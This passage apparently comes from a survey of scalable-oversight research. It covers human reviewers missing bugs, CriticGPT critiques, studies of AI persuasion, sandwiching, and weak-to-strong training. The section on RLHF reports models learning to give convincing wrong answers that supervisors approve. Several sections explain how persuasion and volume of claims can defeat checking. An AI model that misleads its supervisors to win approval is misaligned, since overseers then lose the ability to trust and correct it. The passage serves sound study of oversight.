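People also miss many mistakes in work that they can inspect directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with Python experience judged programs written by a model. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests, but they misjudged 31 per cent of the programs. Other participants had three minutes to check an answer about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The time limit probably explains many of these errors, because the answer key came from people who had no time limit.

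More time doesn't solve the problem completely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written code reviews with reviews by contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The researchers needed to know which bugs the code contained, so they had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also tried each bug on a model and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

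Although this procedure favoured bugs that models overlook, models caught substantially more of them than the human reviewers. The best reviewer was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with rewards to write critiques. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries. They think some people could still outperform the models.

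The models also raised many more false alarms than people did, by reporting imaginary bugs or making trivial complaints. CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate as "quite high". Longer critiques catch more real bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. Increasing the bonus leads to critiques that catch more bugs but raise more false alarms.

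When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. People therefore improved on the model's work, unlike in the lie-detection experiments. One plausible reason is that reviewers can often run the code to check whether a reported bug is real, but have no similar test for an accusation of lying.

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24 per cent of these cases, the person decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

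The comparison overstates how well CriticGPT does, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had picked out, and a convincing critique might lower an answer's rating even if the critique was wrong. Models may also be worse critics of work that nobody can test, since the Qwen3.5 models described earlier missed most of the weak research proposals.

### Judging on the merits

A critique helps only if the person reading it can tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The table gives the change in their ratings, in points, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

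| Human persuader | Change produced by the person | How much more the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in these comparisons had an estimated effect as large as the model's average. In a separate test, models raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

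The models' lead depended on how much they wrote. The models replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes models persuasive in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

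The experiments also included a small comparison between copying successful examples and selecting replies for their predicted effect. Training open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. Training a second model to predict changes of opinion, and using it to choose among at least 12 possible replies, added 2.3 points. Selection therefore worked better than copying, although the copied examples came from models, not persuasive people.

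Participants gave opinions on policy questions, many of which have no provable answer, and nobody asked them to check the models' claims. These results therefore do not measure how often a model could persuade a careful reviewer to accept a faulty program. But a supervisor can't check 25 factual claims in a few minutes either, and one of the models made more than that in an average conversation when told to provide information. Developers could limit how much a model may write in support of its answer and give supervisors time to look up each claim, though the limit would also remove some useful evidence.

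### When approval is the reward

In reward training based on human ratings, the supervisors' weaknesses affect what the model learns. The following invented example uses the formula given earlier for the best possible result of reward training. A model at first gives right answers 40 per cent of the time, obviously wrong ones 50 per cent, and wrong but convincing ones 10 per cent. Supervisors approve 80 per cent of the right answers, 10 per cent of the obviously wrong ones and 90 per cent of the wrong but convincing ones. The reward for an answer is its chance of approval, and a smaller β means stronger training.

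| | Right answers | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 46% | 23% |
| β = 0.2 | 69% | 81% | 83% |
| β = 0.1 | 59% | 84% | 90% |
| β = 0.05 | 35% | 86% | 90% |

At first, training improves the model by removing obvious mistakes. Stronger training then replaces right answers with convincing wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, so supervisors who look only at their own ratings would think the model was steadily improving. Supervisors also become much worse at catching the remaining mistakes, even when the model is most accurate.

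Wen and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing models before and after reward training. On the reading task, a second model trained on human judgements supplied the reward. On the programming task, programs earned the reward by passing two simple tests, which roughly matched how the human evaluators checked programs. In all three experiments, approval rose but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

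| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

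*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the code behind these results. On the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward never saw the story. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

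Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the human evaluations.

The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary reward training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released systems trained on users' feedback. Neither reading experiment tests the case that matters most here, where the model has what it needs to answer but the grader can't check the answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model and the grader usually both lacked the necessary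 part of the story, and in the corrected experiment they both had it.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many researchers expect supervision to keep working for some time after models overtake people, because checking an answer usually takes less skill than producing it. McAleese and colleagues start from this premise, although they expect even experts to soon reach the limit of what they can check. Checking is clearly easier for some tasks. Anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, and Lean can check a proof that no mathematician could have found.

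It holds less well when a person has to confirm that a long piece of work contains no mistakes. A program can pass a few tests and still be faulty, whereas a single failed test is enough to reveal a fault. If an argument has 50 steps and a reviewer wrongly doubts 2 per cent of sound steps, she will find fault with 64 per cent of sound arguments. To reduce that to 10 per cent, she could wrongly doubt only about one sound step in 500.

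Checking an answer can also require most of the work of producing it. Someone checking whether a book summary has left out anything important has to read the whole book. If someone lies about a private event, there may be no evidence to consult. And people often skip even easy checks, as they do with the bat-and-ball problem.

A critic model can help the supervisor by pointing to one possible mistake, since judging a single claim is often much easier than judging the whole answer. This works best when the critic also gives the supervisor a test to run or a passage to read. It doesn't protect against mistakes that both the critic and the supervisor miss.

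### Testing supervision with non-experts

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising models that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Such methods are hard to test, because somebody has to know whether the supervision worked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end.

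The non-experts have a useful but unreliable assistant and no certain way to check its answers. Everybody might be in the same position with a more capable model. If a method works repeatedly in such tests, researchers have some reason to trust it on tasks for which no expert is good enough.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter model. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, the 57-subject test described earlier, and questions about long stories, with five minutes for each story question. They could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

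| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On the reading task, they asked it for quotations, which they could look up in the story. On MMLU, they often asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model's answers were consistent.

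They still trusted some wrong answers too much. When the combined vote on an MMLU question showed the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. The experiment was also small, with only four people per task counted in the results, because the researchers left out one unusually strong participant from each group. And it was fairly easy, because participants saw the right answer after every question. That let them find out which methods worked, which real supervisors often can't do.

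Sandwiching needs tasks on which some people are reliable, as lie detection shows. Suppose experts are right about 60 per cent of statements and their mistakes are independent of everyone else's. By the formula given earlier for imperfect answer keys, a supervision method that was right 90 per cent of the time would agree with the experts on 58 per cent of the statements, and one that was right 54 per cent of the time would agree on 51 per cent. A 36-point difference in accuracy would appear as a 7-point difference in agreement. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating tasks whose correct answers they already know, for example by showing people a video and asking them to lie about it, or by having contractors insert known bugs into code.

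Suitable tasks also become scarcer as models improve. Leading models now do so well on MMLU that a non-expert could hardly improve on their answers. Researchers can still use weaker models or harder questions, but then they have to assume that a method that worked below the experts' level will also work above it.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In another kind of test, a small model takes the supervisor's place. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the usual procedure for weak-to-strong training. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers. It then labels new questions, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. Finally, researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

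gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Lang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter student and a teacher with 1.8 billion.

| Questions | Teacher | Student taught by the teacher | Student taught with correct answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| Yes-or-no reading | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |
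| Everyday reasoning | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |

The student beat its teacher on all three sets but still fell well short of what it could do. How much a student can gain depends partly on whether the teacher's mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose a teacher labels 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and its mistakes are random. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so it minimises its average penalty, at 0.72 bits, by giving the right answer a probability of 80 per cent every time. If it then always gives the answer it rates most likely, it will be right every time and recover the whole gap between the teacher's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

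Now suppose the teacher is still right 80 per cent of the time, but always wrong on one recognisable kind of question. A student that always assigns the right answer a probability of 80 per cent still has a penalty of 0.72 bits, but one that learns to predict the teacher's errors can reduce its penalty to zero. Training therefore favours copying the mistake, and a student that copies it perfectly recovers none of the gap. The student might not copy the mistake if the pattern is hard to learn or training stops early.

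Lang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the student to estimate whether it already knows each answer. If it probably does, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns mainly from the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This raised the share of the gap recovered to 71, 41 and 45 per cent. But the student learned to judge its own knowledge from other questions that were labelled with correct answers, so the method also needs reliable labels.

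Trusting the student's own predictions can also make it less accurate. With GPT-2 as the teacher, an older method that gives those predictions extra weight lowered the student's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions to 62 per cent, below the teacher's 65.

Human supervisors make both scattered and shared errors. A tired reviewer who overlooks a bug makes a scattered error, which a student model may learn to ignore. Approving an answer because it contains many confident claims is more likely to be a shared error, which hiring more raters would do little to remove. A developer could learn more by giving a few raters enough time and tools to check a random sample of answers thoroughly, then looking for patterns in the mistakes that ordinary raters had approved.
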